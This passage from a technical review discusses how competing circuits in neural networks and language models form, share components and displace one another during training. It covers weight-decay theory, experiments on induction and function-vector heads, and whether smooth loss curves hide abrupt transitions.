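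When the starting weights were large, there was no race between circuits. The networks still fitted their training tasks, but they used their initial random features, built no shared pathway and failed on new pairs. The simple calculation above is consistent with this, since differences in speed have less time to build up when every circuit starts out stronger.

Saxe and colleagues get exact results by making strong assumptions. They fix the gates in advance for every input, use squared error, and don't explain how a network would learn its own gates. A transformer has to learn which tokens to attend to and which neurons to activate. However, on one small logic task, a gated network with well-chosen gates closely matched the learning curve of an ordinary network, so fixing the gates doesn't always prevent the results from applying to ordinary networks.

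The equations also limit which pathways compete. Under suitable starting conditions, they separate into independent equations, one for each underlying pattern in the data. Pathways compete when they supply the same pattern, and learning one pattern doesn't slow the learning of another. If language models behave similarly, we should look for competition within narrow behaviours, not between, say, spelling and arithmetic.

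The circuit that wins the race can also differ from the one the theorem predicts. The fastest-learning circuit wins the race, but weight decay favours the circuit that needs the smallest parameters. Often these will be the same circuit, since one that works for many examples learns faster and needs no extra parameters for each of them. In grokking, however, the memorising circuit learns faster, and weight decay later leads the generalising circuit to replace it.

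### Where pretraining departs from the assumptions

The single-winner result holds only if the circuits give identical outputs on the training data, each circuit has its own parameters, and training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. A sharp switch like grokking also requires that no intermediate circuits exist between the memorising and generalising ones. All four assumptions are hard to meet in pretraining.

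The assumption that competing circuits have identical outputs is the hardest to defend. A circuit that has memorised "Alan Turing" and an induction head make the same prediction after "Alan" in a document about Turing, but different predictions in one about Alan Baker. Moving weight between them therefore changes the model's predictions. Even with $\kappa$ above 2, training will keep a rival circuit if it lowers the prediction loss by more than its penalty. A language model combines many families of circuits with different functions, so the theorem applies, at most, to circuits that perform the same function on the same text.

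Efficiency also gets harder to measure on ordinary text. For a circuit that answers every training example correctly, larger logits always reduce the loss, so efficiency can be measured by how small a norm the circuit needs to produce them. But much of ordinary text has no single right continuation, so past some point larger logits make the model overconfident and raise its loss. The theorem allows almost any training loss, so it still holds when accuracy is imperfect. However, we learn little from comparing two circuits' norms at equal logits if the circuits make different mistakes.

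The theorem covers any number of circuits, so intermediate circuits don't contradict it, but they can change what it means in practice. With eleven circuits whose norms are evenly spaced from 1 to 2, the best circuit supplies 23% of the output at $\kappa = 1.2$ and 81% at $\kappa = 1.8$. It supplies all of the output only when $\kappa$ is at least 2. If efficiencies in language models are as widely spread as Varma and colleagues expect, many circuits will probably share the output unequally below the threshold.

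The theorem adds up a separate penalty for each circuit, which assumes that no two circuits share parameters. When circuits do share parameters, weight decay penalizes the shared ones only once, so removing one circuit reduces the total penalty by less than that circuit's full norm. Keeping a competing circuit may add almost nothing to the penalty if most of its parameters also belong to a circuit that is needed anyway.

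Experiments can partly show whether pretraining gets close to the lowest point. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 checkpoints from the pretraining of the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a language model. The parameter norm grew throughout, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. In preliminary tests of weight decay, the norm still grew at standard strengths and stopped growing only when the decay was unusually strong.

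T5's parameter norm rose during training, whereas in the grokking experiments the norm fell as the efficient circuit took over. The rise suggests that T5 was still mainly reducing error and had not settled into a balance between error and penalty. This isn't conclusive, because the total norm can grow even while one circuit replaces another. Successive T5 checkpoints became more alike in the relative sizes of their parameters, which makes a large shift late in training less likely, although small changes can add up over many steps.

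### What κ means in a transformer

In a plain MLP, $\kappa$ is the number of layers, so with ordinary weight decay, one with two or more layers should end with a single winner. Most language models have dozens of layers, but depth alone doesn't show that they are far above the threshold, because they also contain normalisation layers, which rescale a token's record to a standard size before the next part of the model reads it.

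A network is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying all its parameters by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^k$. *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* (2019) lists how each kind of layer changes this degree. A linear layer adds 1, while a normalisation layer resets the degree to 0 because the scale of its input doesn't affect its output. Layers before the last normalisation layer therefore don't contribute to the network's degree.

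Merrill et al. (2020) prove that a transformer without biases has a degree of homogeneity of approximately 1, or 2 with a linear layer that turns the final representation into scores. Removing the gain, a set of learned multipliers that usually follows each normalisation, lowers the total from 2 to 1. If we read this degree as $\kappa$, the presence or absence of the gain is enough to determine whether there is a single winner or a 4 to 1 split between circuits with norms 1 and 2.

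The theorem depends on what happens when one circuit grows and the others stay the same, and the degree of the whole network is not quite the right measure of this. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes a transformer's logits as a sum of every layer's output, all multiplied by a common scale that normalisation sets from their total. When one circuit grows, the total rises and the common scale falls for every circuit.

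Suppose the rest of the model contributes a vector of length 1 and the circuit contributes a vector of length $a$ at right angles to it. After normalisation, the circuit's part has length $a/\sqrt{1+a^2}$. Doubling $a$ from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles this length, but doubling it from 1 to 2 raises it by only 26%. The exponent falls as the circuit grows, so no single $\kappa$ describes the circuit. The parameters that set an attention head's pattern don't follow a power law at all. Enlarging them mostly makes the head focus more narrowly, and once it attends to a single token, enlarging them further changes almost nothing.

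Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, can also make a circuit's total norm the wrong measure of how strongly training disfavours it. In *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) show that in networks with residual connections, biases or normalisation, different parameters have to grow at different rates to scale the output evenly. They also show that, under certain conditions, training that continues long after the network has fitted every example approaches a solution that minimises the size of only some of the parameters. In ResNet-18, an image network, these are the weights and biases of the last layer.

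This result assumes no weight decay and a network that classifies all its training data correctly, so it doesn't carry over directly to pretraining. Ordinary weight decay does penalise the earlier layers. But Kunin and colleagues also describe an older finding that supports the theorem's general idea, because it shows that depth can favour concentration even when nothing explicitly penalises large parameters. It concerns simple linear networks where each input has its own chain of $D$ parameters. With larger $D$, training without weight decay approaches solutions that use fewer inputs. The implicit penalty on an input grows as its strength to the power $2/D$, the same form as the penalty in Theorem D.4 with $D$ in place of $\kappa$.

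How large a circuit's parameters need to be may also depend on which layer it is in. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1 to the residual stream, the stream's length is about $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ layers. A later layer needs an output of similar length to overwrite what is there, so the output must be four times as long after 64 layers as after 4. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives this argument and suggests that the extra length probably comes from the normalization gains, since weight decay keeps the other weights small. Two circuits could then have very different effects even if their other weights were equally large. To compare their efficiency, a researcher would have to decide whether to count the gains and how to divide a gain that several circuits share.

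## Do rival mechanisms also help each other?

The single-winner theorem of Varma and colleagues assumes that every circuit has its own parameters. Real circuits often share parts, and this sharing can make a circuit easier to learn than it would be without its rival.

### A losing strategy that needs the winner

The best-documented case is the character-labelling network of Singh and colleagues, which first matched each new character to labelled examples in its input and later relied on recall. The network has two layers of eight attention heads, has no MLP layers, and represents each token with 64 numbers. It learned 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, with 20 images per class.

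To measure each strategy separately, Singh and colleagues built inputs on which the other fails. When they replaced the labels with 0 and 1, only matching could work. To isolate recall, they left out the matching character but kept the correct label, attached to the wrong image. On these inputs, the network picked the correct label 98.7% of the time by the end of training, against 50% for guessing between the two. When they left out the correct label as well, accuracy was only 0.08%, even in a run 16 times as long, against about 0.008% for guessing among all the labels. The winning strategy is therefore a hybrid that recalls which label belongs to a character but has to find that label among the examples.

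In both strategies, second-layer heads at the character to be labelled attend to the label whose representation fits that character, and copy that label to the output. The strategies differ in what the first layer adds to the label's representation. For matching, first-layer heads at each label attend to the token before it, so the label's representation includes the preceding image. For recall, they attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues think this turns the label's representation into something like a typical image of its class, but they could not check this directly.

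This fits the finding that swapping in the final second layer barely changed how earlier checkpoints behaved. Singh and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they froze the first layer at a chosen checkpoint and gave the second layer its later values. The network still behaved as it had at that checkpoint.

Sharing a layer explains why matching can be learned faster with a rival than without one. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data where labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that only matching could work. Its loss plateaued, although matching had appeared quickly on the ordinary data, where it had a rival. When they gave the new network the finished second layer from the ordinary run, it learned matching quickly.

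That second layer might have been useful only because matching had shaped it earlier. A follow-up test therefore used second layers from a network trained only on data that required recall. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences let the new network learn matching, while earlier and later ones did not. A partly formed recall circuit can supply the search that matching needs, but a finished one is probably too specialised.

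But recall can develop without matching. When Singh and colleagues stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, matching never appeared, yet recall developed on almost the same schedule as it had without this change.

### A model with four vectors

Singh and colleagues reproduce this rise and fall by running gradient descent on four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with the loss

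$$L = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The starred vectors are the targets. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so an error is zero only when all three of its vectors are right together. Matching uses $a$, $b$ and $c$, and recall uses $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, and $a$ and $d$ stand for the first layer's two uses.

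Because the two errors are multiplied, reducing either one to zero makes the product zero when $\mu = 0$. When $\mu$ is positive, matching leaves some loss, and only recall can bring the product to zero. The last term equals $\alpha\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert d\rVert^2$, so it is zero only if $a$ or $d$ is zero.

In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20, which makes recall slower to learn. With $\mu$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.1, matching forms first. Recall then develops using the same $b$ and $c$, and $a$ shrinks to zero. With $\mu = 0$, matching becomes dominant and stays dominant. The simulation also showed recall getting slightly worse just as matching was nearly complete. Singh and colleagues then checked their transformer's loss curves and found the same small setback.

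The model shows that a shared part and a contested part together can produce this sequence of events. It doesn't explain why only one mechanism can win, because the last term of the loss builds in that outcome. In the real network, some of the eight first-layer heads could in principle have attended to the previous token and the others to the label itself.

The model implies that matching should persist if it is faster to learn than recall and no worse in the long run. Matching was probably worse because the example was usually a different drawing of the same character as the image to be labelled. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the two images identical, and matching persisted. It also persisted in 12-layer transformers with MLP layers, but that comparison is less complete because matching had only partly faded in the ordinary run when training ended.

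Which mechanism wins thus depends on a detail of the data, and the outcome may change. In two-layer networks with MLP layers and only five images per character, matching faded and later came back.

### Sharing a part doesn't guarantee cooperation

In the three-layer transformers of Musat and colleagues, a small change in the starting values could abruptly change which circuit won, except between the two induction circuits that share the layer-1 head. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 also shares the layer-3 head with the circuit in layers 2 and 3, but the boundary between those two is still sharp. The layer-3 head has to search what layer 1 has written for one circuit and what layer 2 has written for the other. Sharing a component helps when both circuits need it to do the same thing, as with the second layer in the character network.

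Circuits can also help each other indirectly. Strong starting parts predicted a win for the circuit in layers 2 and 3, but not for the others. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a strong start both in its own searching part and in that of its direct opponent, the circuit in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that this opponent held back the third circuit, which made it easier for the circuit in layers 1 and 2 to win. If three heads can produce effects like this, we may learn little about a large model by comparing its circuits two at a time.

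### Predicting the switch from outputs

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* found a similar overlap in two-layer transformers, but with the layers reversed. Each training sequence moved between ten states according to one of a fixed set of random rules. The network could generalise by estimating the rule from the sequence itself, which also works for new rules, or memorise by identifying which training rule was in use and recalling it. In their more accurate versions, both strategies need the first layer to attend to the previous state, but the second layer searches for earlier occurrences of the current state when generalising and takes in the whole sequence when memorising. With an intermediate number of training rules, the network generalised first and memorised later, the reverse of the order in grokking.

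Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict switches of this kind without looking inside the network. They treat its output as a weighted average of an ideal memorising predictor $M$ and an ideal generalising predictor $G$, with weights $w_M$ and $w_G$ given by

$$\log\frac{w_M}{w_G} = \gamma N^{1-\rho}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

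$N$ is the amount of training, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, measured by the compressed size of their code and data. Early in training, the complexity term matters more and favours the simpler generalising predictor. The loss advantage of memorising grows with $N$ and eventually outweighs the complexity term. A greater variety of training tasks makes memorising more complex, and the time until the switch to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

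Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\gamma$, $\rho$ and $\beta$ to the outputs of transformers on three kinds of task: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. The predicted weights correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with how close the outputs were to each predictor. This is close to what the shift claim requires, because loss and compressed size don't depend on which circuit grew, though the balance between them depends on parameters fitted to the network's behaviour. The fitted complexity penalty fell as the MLP layers got wider, so wider networks memorised more.

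In the formula, the strategies' weights change gradually, and neither reaches exactly zero. The formula cannot show whether the strategies share components, and it assumes there are only two, while a language model probably has many more.

### Suppressing one strategy in BERT

Experiments on natural text are rarer because researchers have to retrain the model to intervene in its development. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a 12-layer transformer that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. They trained it on Wikipedia and a collection of books.

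Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head may attend from "nests" to "ugly" and another from "nests" to "builds". This pattern appeared abruptly in ordinary training, at the start of a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the model got much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

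Chen and colleagues controlled the pattern by adding a term to the loss for every pair of grammatically connected words, based on the highest attention weight that any head placed between them. Penalising this attention suppressed the pattern, and rewarding it encouraged the pattern. The table shows averages over three runs. The loss shown is for filling in hidden words and excludes the added term. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the grammatical sentence.

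| Grammatical attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score at 100,000 steps | Grammar score at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training hurt both measures. It also led the model to adopt another strategy, visible as a sudden improvement in the loss at about step 6,000. Chen and colleagues think this strategy relies more on words from a wide stretch of text and less on nearby grammar. Under suppression, the model got better at using long contexts before short ones, and its attention depended less on distance.

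Since the improvement came earlier than any similar one in ordinary training, they conclude that the two strategies compete. The timing leaves some doubt, because the grammatical pattern has not yet emerged at step 6,000 of an ordinary run, so no established circuit is there to suppress the alternative. Early traces of the pattern may already interfere with the alternative. But the penalty also pushes attention away from grammatical neighbours, which may have helped build the alternative directly.

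The alternative also seems to help the grammatical pattern if it gets only a short head start. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues suggest that during suppression the model had learned associations that made the pattern easier to build. With longer suppression, the pattern appeared later and more weakly. Once the alternative had fully emerged, the abrupt rise in grammatical attention no longer occurred. Ending suppression while the alternative was emerging produced the worst models.

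As in the character network, the help depended on timing. It lowered the loss only slightly, and that benefit was gone by step 300,000. Chen and colleagues didn't identify the components behind the alternative strategy, so we don't know whether the two strategies share any heads.

In ordinary training, the model's use of short and long contexts improved at about the same time, around when the grammatical pattern appeared. The checkpoints were too far apart to show whether one improved slightly earlier. This looks more like coexistence than one strategy displacing the other, even if each slows the other at some stage.

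### Induction heads that change roles

The best evidence that models trained to predict the next token reuse components comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head produces a compact summary of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding these summaries to the model's calculation can make it perform the task even when the examples in the prompt are useless.

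To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for the same task and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

Yin and Steinhardt followed both kinds of head through training in seven models from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, and their induction behaviour faded as their function-vector behaviour grew. They found no heads that changed from function-vector to induction behaviour.

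In the fully trained models, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning a task from examples, and the gap widened with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. For this behaviour, larger models relied more on one mechanism, contrary to what we would expect if size always encouraged coexistence.

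A language model's predictions improve as it processes more of a text. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this improvement more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank with model size. One mechanism can therefore dominate one behaviour while the model still uses its rival for another.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some induction heads seem to become function-vector heads. Induction may be a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism that later replaces it, but some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall because their attention is spread over more uses. This fits poorly with the finding that ablating function-vector heads with little induction behaviour harms performance.

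### When "competition" is the right word

When circuits share components, seeing one replace another is not enough to establish that they compete, because the new circuit may also have formed from parts of the old one. Researchers have to strengthen or weaken one circuit during training and measure the effect on the other.

In the character network, recall helps matching at first, but a fully formed recall circuit prevents matching from appearing. Blocking matching barely changes how recall develops. The two strategies compete for the first layer, but "competition" is a misleading description of the network as a whole because both benefit from the same second layer.

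BERT provides weaker evidence of competition, since the penalty may have helped the alternative directly. There is no such intervention for the Pythia models, so "change of role" is a safer description. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see how this affects function-vector heads. Induction heads would be helpers if function-vector heads then formed later or not at all, and competitors if they formed sooner. The character network suggests a third possibility, that the earlier mechanism makes little difference to the later one even though both use the same heads.

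## What happens to abrupt transitions when a model learns many things at once?

In small networks that learn a single task, the loss often drops suddenly when a new circuit forms, whereas the loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly. One explanation is that circuits in large models also form abruptly, but so many form at different times that the individual drops blend into a smooth curve. Another is that most learning in large models is gradual, and small networks change suddenly because their one task has an all-or-nothing solution.

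If a circuit forms abruptly, researchers can compare checkpoints from just before and after to look for rival circuits that fade at the same time. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints won't show much if circuits grow gradually, because strength may shift from one circuit to another over a whole training run.

### How steps can add up to a smooth curve

Nanda and colleagues speculated that phase transitions are everywhere in training, and that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small ones. Their reason is that the parts of a circuit depend on each other. For example, neither head of an induction circuit is much use without the other. While both parts are weak, each gets little gradient. As one improves, the gradient on the other grows, so the circuit develops faster and faster until little error remains. In their network for adding five-digit numbers, the loss on each digit of the answer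 had its own sudden drop, while the total loss showed only small bumps.

Michaud and colleagues turned a similar idea into a theory of loss curves in 2023, the quantization model. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build on it. The theory divides what a network learns into separate skills, or quanta, and assumes that the network either has a skill or lacks it. The network learns the skills in order of how often the data require them. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill has frequency $p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and lacking a skill costs the same on every example that requires it. After $K$ skills, the loss is

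$$L(K) - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>K} p_k \approx \text{constant} \times K^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no skill can remove. This is a power law, the smooth shape that researchers see when they plot the loss of language models against size or data.

The table shows the case $\alpha = 1$, where the second skill is a quarter as common as the first, the third is a ninth as common, and so on.

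| Skills learned | Removable loss still left | Share of the remaining loss that the latest skill removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

Each time the number of learned skills grows tenfold, the remaining loss falls to about a tenth. The model improves abruptly on examples that require the 100th skill, but the total remaining loss falls by only 1%.

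Later transitions also overlap. Suppose the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, and that the first skill takes 100 training steps, the tenth 10,000 and the hundredth a million. Suppose also that each skill grows like the simple two-parameter circuit in the race for the remaining error, from a starting strength of one millionth. When the tenth skill reaches half strength, no other skill is between 10% and 90% of full strength. When the hundredth reaches half strength, 17 skills are in that range, and their transitions merge into one slope.

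Abrupt steps can therefore produce a smooth curve. But skills that improve gradually can produce the same curve, so we can't tell from the total loss which explanation is right.

### A transition that averaging did not hide

The best-known abrupt transition in language models is the formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, these heads formed during a short period early in training, as in-context learning improved sharply. One-layer models, which can't build the circuit, showed no such change. The transition was visible as a small bump even in the total training loss.

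An induction head helps with any text that repeats itself, so the quantization model would predict an early step large enough to see. The same may be true of the grammatical attention pattern that Chen and colleagues suppressed in BERT. We can't infer from these two cases how a model learns the many narrower skills that come later.

### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for smaller transitions by tracking the loss on each token separately instead of averaging it over the data. Because a single prediction can depend on several skills learned at different times, they also split each token's loss by direction in parameter space.

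Each training step moves the model through a space with one dimension for every parameter. At regular intervals, the researchers picked the direction in which the loss curved most sharply, at right angles to the directions they already had. For a direction $b$ of length 1, the change in the loss on example $x$ that comes from moving along $b$ is approximately

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

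The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the model moved along $b$. If the slope is −2 and the model moves 0.1, movement along $b$ accounts for a change of −0.2 in the loss. The full method adds a correction for curvature, which made little difference. Adding up these changes over training gives a curve for each example and direction. An algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

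Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying, since only 51% of the answers in the best group involved a carry. Grouping the curves for single directions produced a group in which 97% did. They called a breakthrough hidden if a group's curves bent most sharply, on average, after step 1,000, when the total loss had already flattened. By this measure, 35.5% of the single-direction groups had hidden breakthroughs, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

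They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. One group of examples involved predicting "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". For some of these groups, the loss changed suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss curve stayed smooth.

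This supports the averaging explanation, but the measure of hidden breakthroughs is weak evidence of abruptness. Every curve has a point where it bends most sharply, even if it bends gently, so the 35.5% is better evidence of when groups changed than of how suddenly. The researchers calculated this share only for addition, and for English the evidence is the shape of selected curves. A larger model would be harder to study because the method requires closely spaced checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations.

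### Skills with known boundaries

Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 tasks that they had defined themselves, so they didn't have to find the skills. In each task, the network had to report whether two bits of its input differed. The loss on each task fell sharply at its own time, and the transition in the average loss lasted 22.6 times as long as the transition for the median task. The network tended to learn tasks earlier if they came up more often, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

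The order depends on difficulty as well as frequency, and a skill gets easier once the network has learned part of it. Minniti and colleagues estimate that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency. They tested this with compound tasks that built on simpler ones. When the compound tasks were only slightly more common than the simpler ones, the network learned the simpler tasks first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the compound tasks first, apparently by a direct shortcut. The data can therefore determine whether a network learns a compound task through simpler ones or directly.

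In a less artificial test, a three-layer transformer learned to write numbers in words from 300 examples. The researchers recovered 13 candidate skills from its checkpoints. Three were almost complete by the first saved checkpoint, and the rest developed in separate bursts between about steps 250 and 1,500. Their method assumes that an example either uses a skill or doesn't, but lets a skill develop at any pace, so it didn't force the bursts to appear.

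A model rebuilt from these skills chose the same next token as the original 84.7% of the time. Minniti and colleagues haven't tried the method on natural language or large language models. They acknowledge that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

### A theory of waiting times

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher who ran all the checks alone, includes tests on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Dong proposes that abilities appear abruptly because a circuit with one part missing is almost useless. In this account, the last missing parts have to line up by chance at the same moment, so the waiting time depends on how many are missing. In small transformers, a five-part circuit that lacked three parts took about as long to complete as a three-part circuit built from scratch.

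Dong tested whether real circuits are all-or-nothing by ablating single attention heads in early training checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. In 32 cases where the test could distinguish all-or-nothing circuits from ones whose parts contribute separately, ablating one head left a median of 17% of the ability. Separate contributions should have left at least half.

But a head only counted as a part if ablating it did serious damage, so the test partly guaranteed a large drop. Ten of the 32 cases also failed to meet the stricter standard that Dong had set in advance. And a circuit that needs all its parts once formed could still have grown slowly.

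A prediction about timing did better. In five Pythia models, induction heads took about 1.24 times as many training steps to reach half strength as heads that attend to the previous token. Dong applied this ratio to six other Pythia models and predicted the timing with a median error of 5%. Five of the six were trained on a deduplicated version of the same data, so they weren't very different from the first five. OLMo-1B, which is from another model family, had almost the same ratio.

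That makes the formation of induction heads more predictable, but it doesn't show that the theory behind the prediction is correct. In Dong's tests on circuits with two to four parts, an exponential curve, a power law and a straight line all fitted the waiting times about equally well.

To study how a circuit develops alongside other learning, Dong also continued training a 70-million-parameter model on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages, which reward induction. Induction heads formed in none of the 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26% of the mix or less, but in four of the five runs at 28%.

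Diluting a task with random tokens produced no such threshold in small transformers, and neither did adding one competing skill that the network soon mastered. A threshold appeared when the other data contained 24 competing skills, more than the network had attention heads. Learning other skills therefore seems to block a circuit only while the network can still reduce its error on them.

The order of learning mattered too. After 3,600 steps on ordinary text, the 70-million-parameter model no longer formed induction heads when trained on a mix that had produced them earlier. Resetting the parameters that control where heads attend restored the ability to learn in all six runs, while resetting those that control what heads copy restored it in none. This suggests that the model was already using the heads for other patterns, so the patterns were competing for components.

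Waiting did less harm in larger models, as we would expect if they have more spare heads. But these runs processed text at a much lower rate than ordinary pretraining, where Pythia models form induction heads early without a special mix.

### A second task can change which circuit wins

Learning several things at once may do more than hide transitions. Huang and colleagues first worked out how model size affects the contest between memorising and generalising circuits in clock-face addition. A larger model can memorise more examples, but it also has a smaller critical dataset size, above which the generalising circuit is more efficient. A transformer of width 32 needed about 4,000 examples to generalise almost perfectly, while one of width 64 needed about 3,000. These two limits give four outcomes:

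| Size of the training set | What the model does |
|---|---|
| More than it can memorise | Memorises part of the data, then learns the rule to remove the remaining error |
| Small enough to memorise and well below the critical size | Memorises and never generalises |
| Small enough to memorise and close to the critical size | Ends with a mixture of both circuits |
| Small enough to memorise and above the critical size | Memorises first, then switches to the rule (grokking) |

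Making a model larger can therefore worsen generalisation before improving it. With 2,600 examples, some small models partly generalised, models of width 24 to 40 didn't generalise at all, and larger models began to generalise again.

Huang and colleagues then mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples whose answers were random, so the model could only memorise them. Accuracy on new sums stayed near zero until the models were about 1,570 times as large as the ones that could generalise on addition alone. The number of random examples made little difference.

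They explain that the random task keeps the memorising circuits in use, and only a much larger model has enough spare parameters to learn the rule as well. The efficiency theory doesn't obviously predict this, since the rule should still be a more efficient way to do addition. Shared parameters may be the reason, since a memorising circuit that the network already needs for subtraction takes few extra resources to use for addition. Consistent with this, generalisation appeared in smaller models when the two tasks had separate parameters.

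We can't apply the factor of 1,570 to language models. At least half of the training examples had random answers, whereas facts in ordinary text often have some pattern that a model can use. The researchers also reported the best of three runs at each size. Still, the experiment gives a reason a generalising circuit might lose in a model that also has a lot to memorise, even if it wins easily in a small single-task network.

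### Jumps that come from the measurement

Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score the model. As Huang and colleagues note, Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in larger language models. Steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden new ability when a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and gives no credit for a partly correct answer. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.8 completes such a task 11% of the time. At 0.9 it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 0.99, 90%.

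This objection applies to the memorisation experiment, which measured accuracy. In smaller models, the correct answers could have been gaining probability before any of them became the most likely answer. The objection applies much less to the induction-head transition, because Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by differences in loss. The work on hidden breakthroughs and the 64-task experiment also used loss.

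How abrupt a change looks also depends on the length of the training run. A change that takes 1,000 steps looks sudden in a run of 143,000 steps and gradual in a run of 2,000.

Grouping examples by when their loss dropped most can create steps in the average loss curves, even if the metric is smooth and no skill has formed. If the loss on each of many examples falls by an average of 0.01 per checkpoint over 100 checkpoints, with random variation of about 0.1 in each change, the largest single drop for a typical example will be about 0.26 by chance. Each group's average curve will then show a sharp step when its examples had their largest drop, and that step will be about a quarter as large as the expected fall over the whole run.

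This problem could affect Kangaslahti and colleagues' results because they group examples by the shape of their curves. They also remove examples whose loss rises along a direction, which excluded more than half of the English tokens on average. A control experiment partly answers the objection. When they replaced the sharply curved directions with random ones, the share of groups with hidden breakthroughs in the addition model fell from 35.5% to 3.1%, so grouping and filtering alone don't produce many late changes. It is also reassuring that the groups matched carrying, since the algorithm had no information about carries. For English, however, the researchers chose the final labels after looking at the groups.

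The 64-task experiment doesn't have this problem because its groups existed before training. To test a language model the same way, researchers could define groups by grammar or subject in advance, or find groups in one training run and check whether they change together in another.

### A new circuit need not displace an old one

Even a real transition shows only that a circuit formed. To show that it displaced another circuit, researchers would also have to find one that produced the same behaviour and measure its decline. The jump in in-context learning doesn't provide this evidence, because a model can gain an induction head and still keep the word pairs it had already memorised.

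Some of the results from Wikipedia look more like competition. Kangaslahti and colleagues found that, along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename a noun tended to fall when the loss on similar phrases, such as items in a list, rose, and vice versa. But this conflict is between two kinds of example, and it could come from a single circuit learning to tell them apart.

An abrupt rise in accuracy doesn't show which circuit formed. In one of Dong's tasks, small transformers had to add several earlier tokens, and Dong first assumed that they did. Tests on inputs where a simpler method would fail showed that networks that had to add three or more tokens were using a shortcut with only two parts, although it was less accurate. Nothing showed that the intended circuit had ever begun to form, so the shortcut may not have displaced it.

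One circuit can also displace another without a visible transition. In Nanda and colleagues' clock-face network, this happened while training and test loss stayed almost flat.

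## Do language models shift from memorising to generalising during pretraining?

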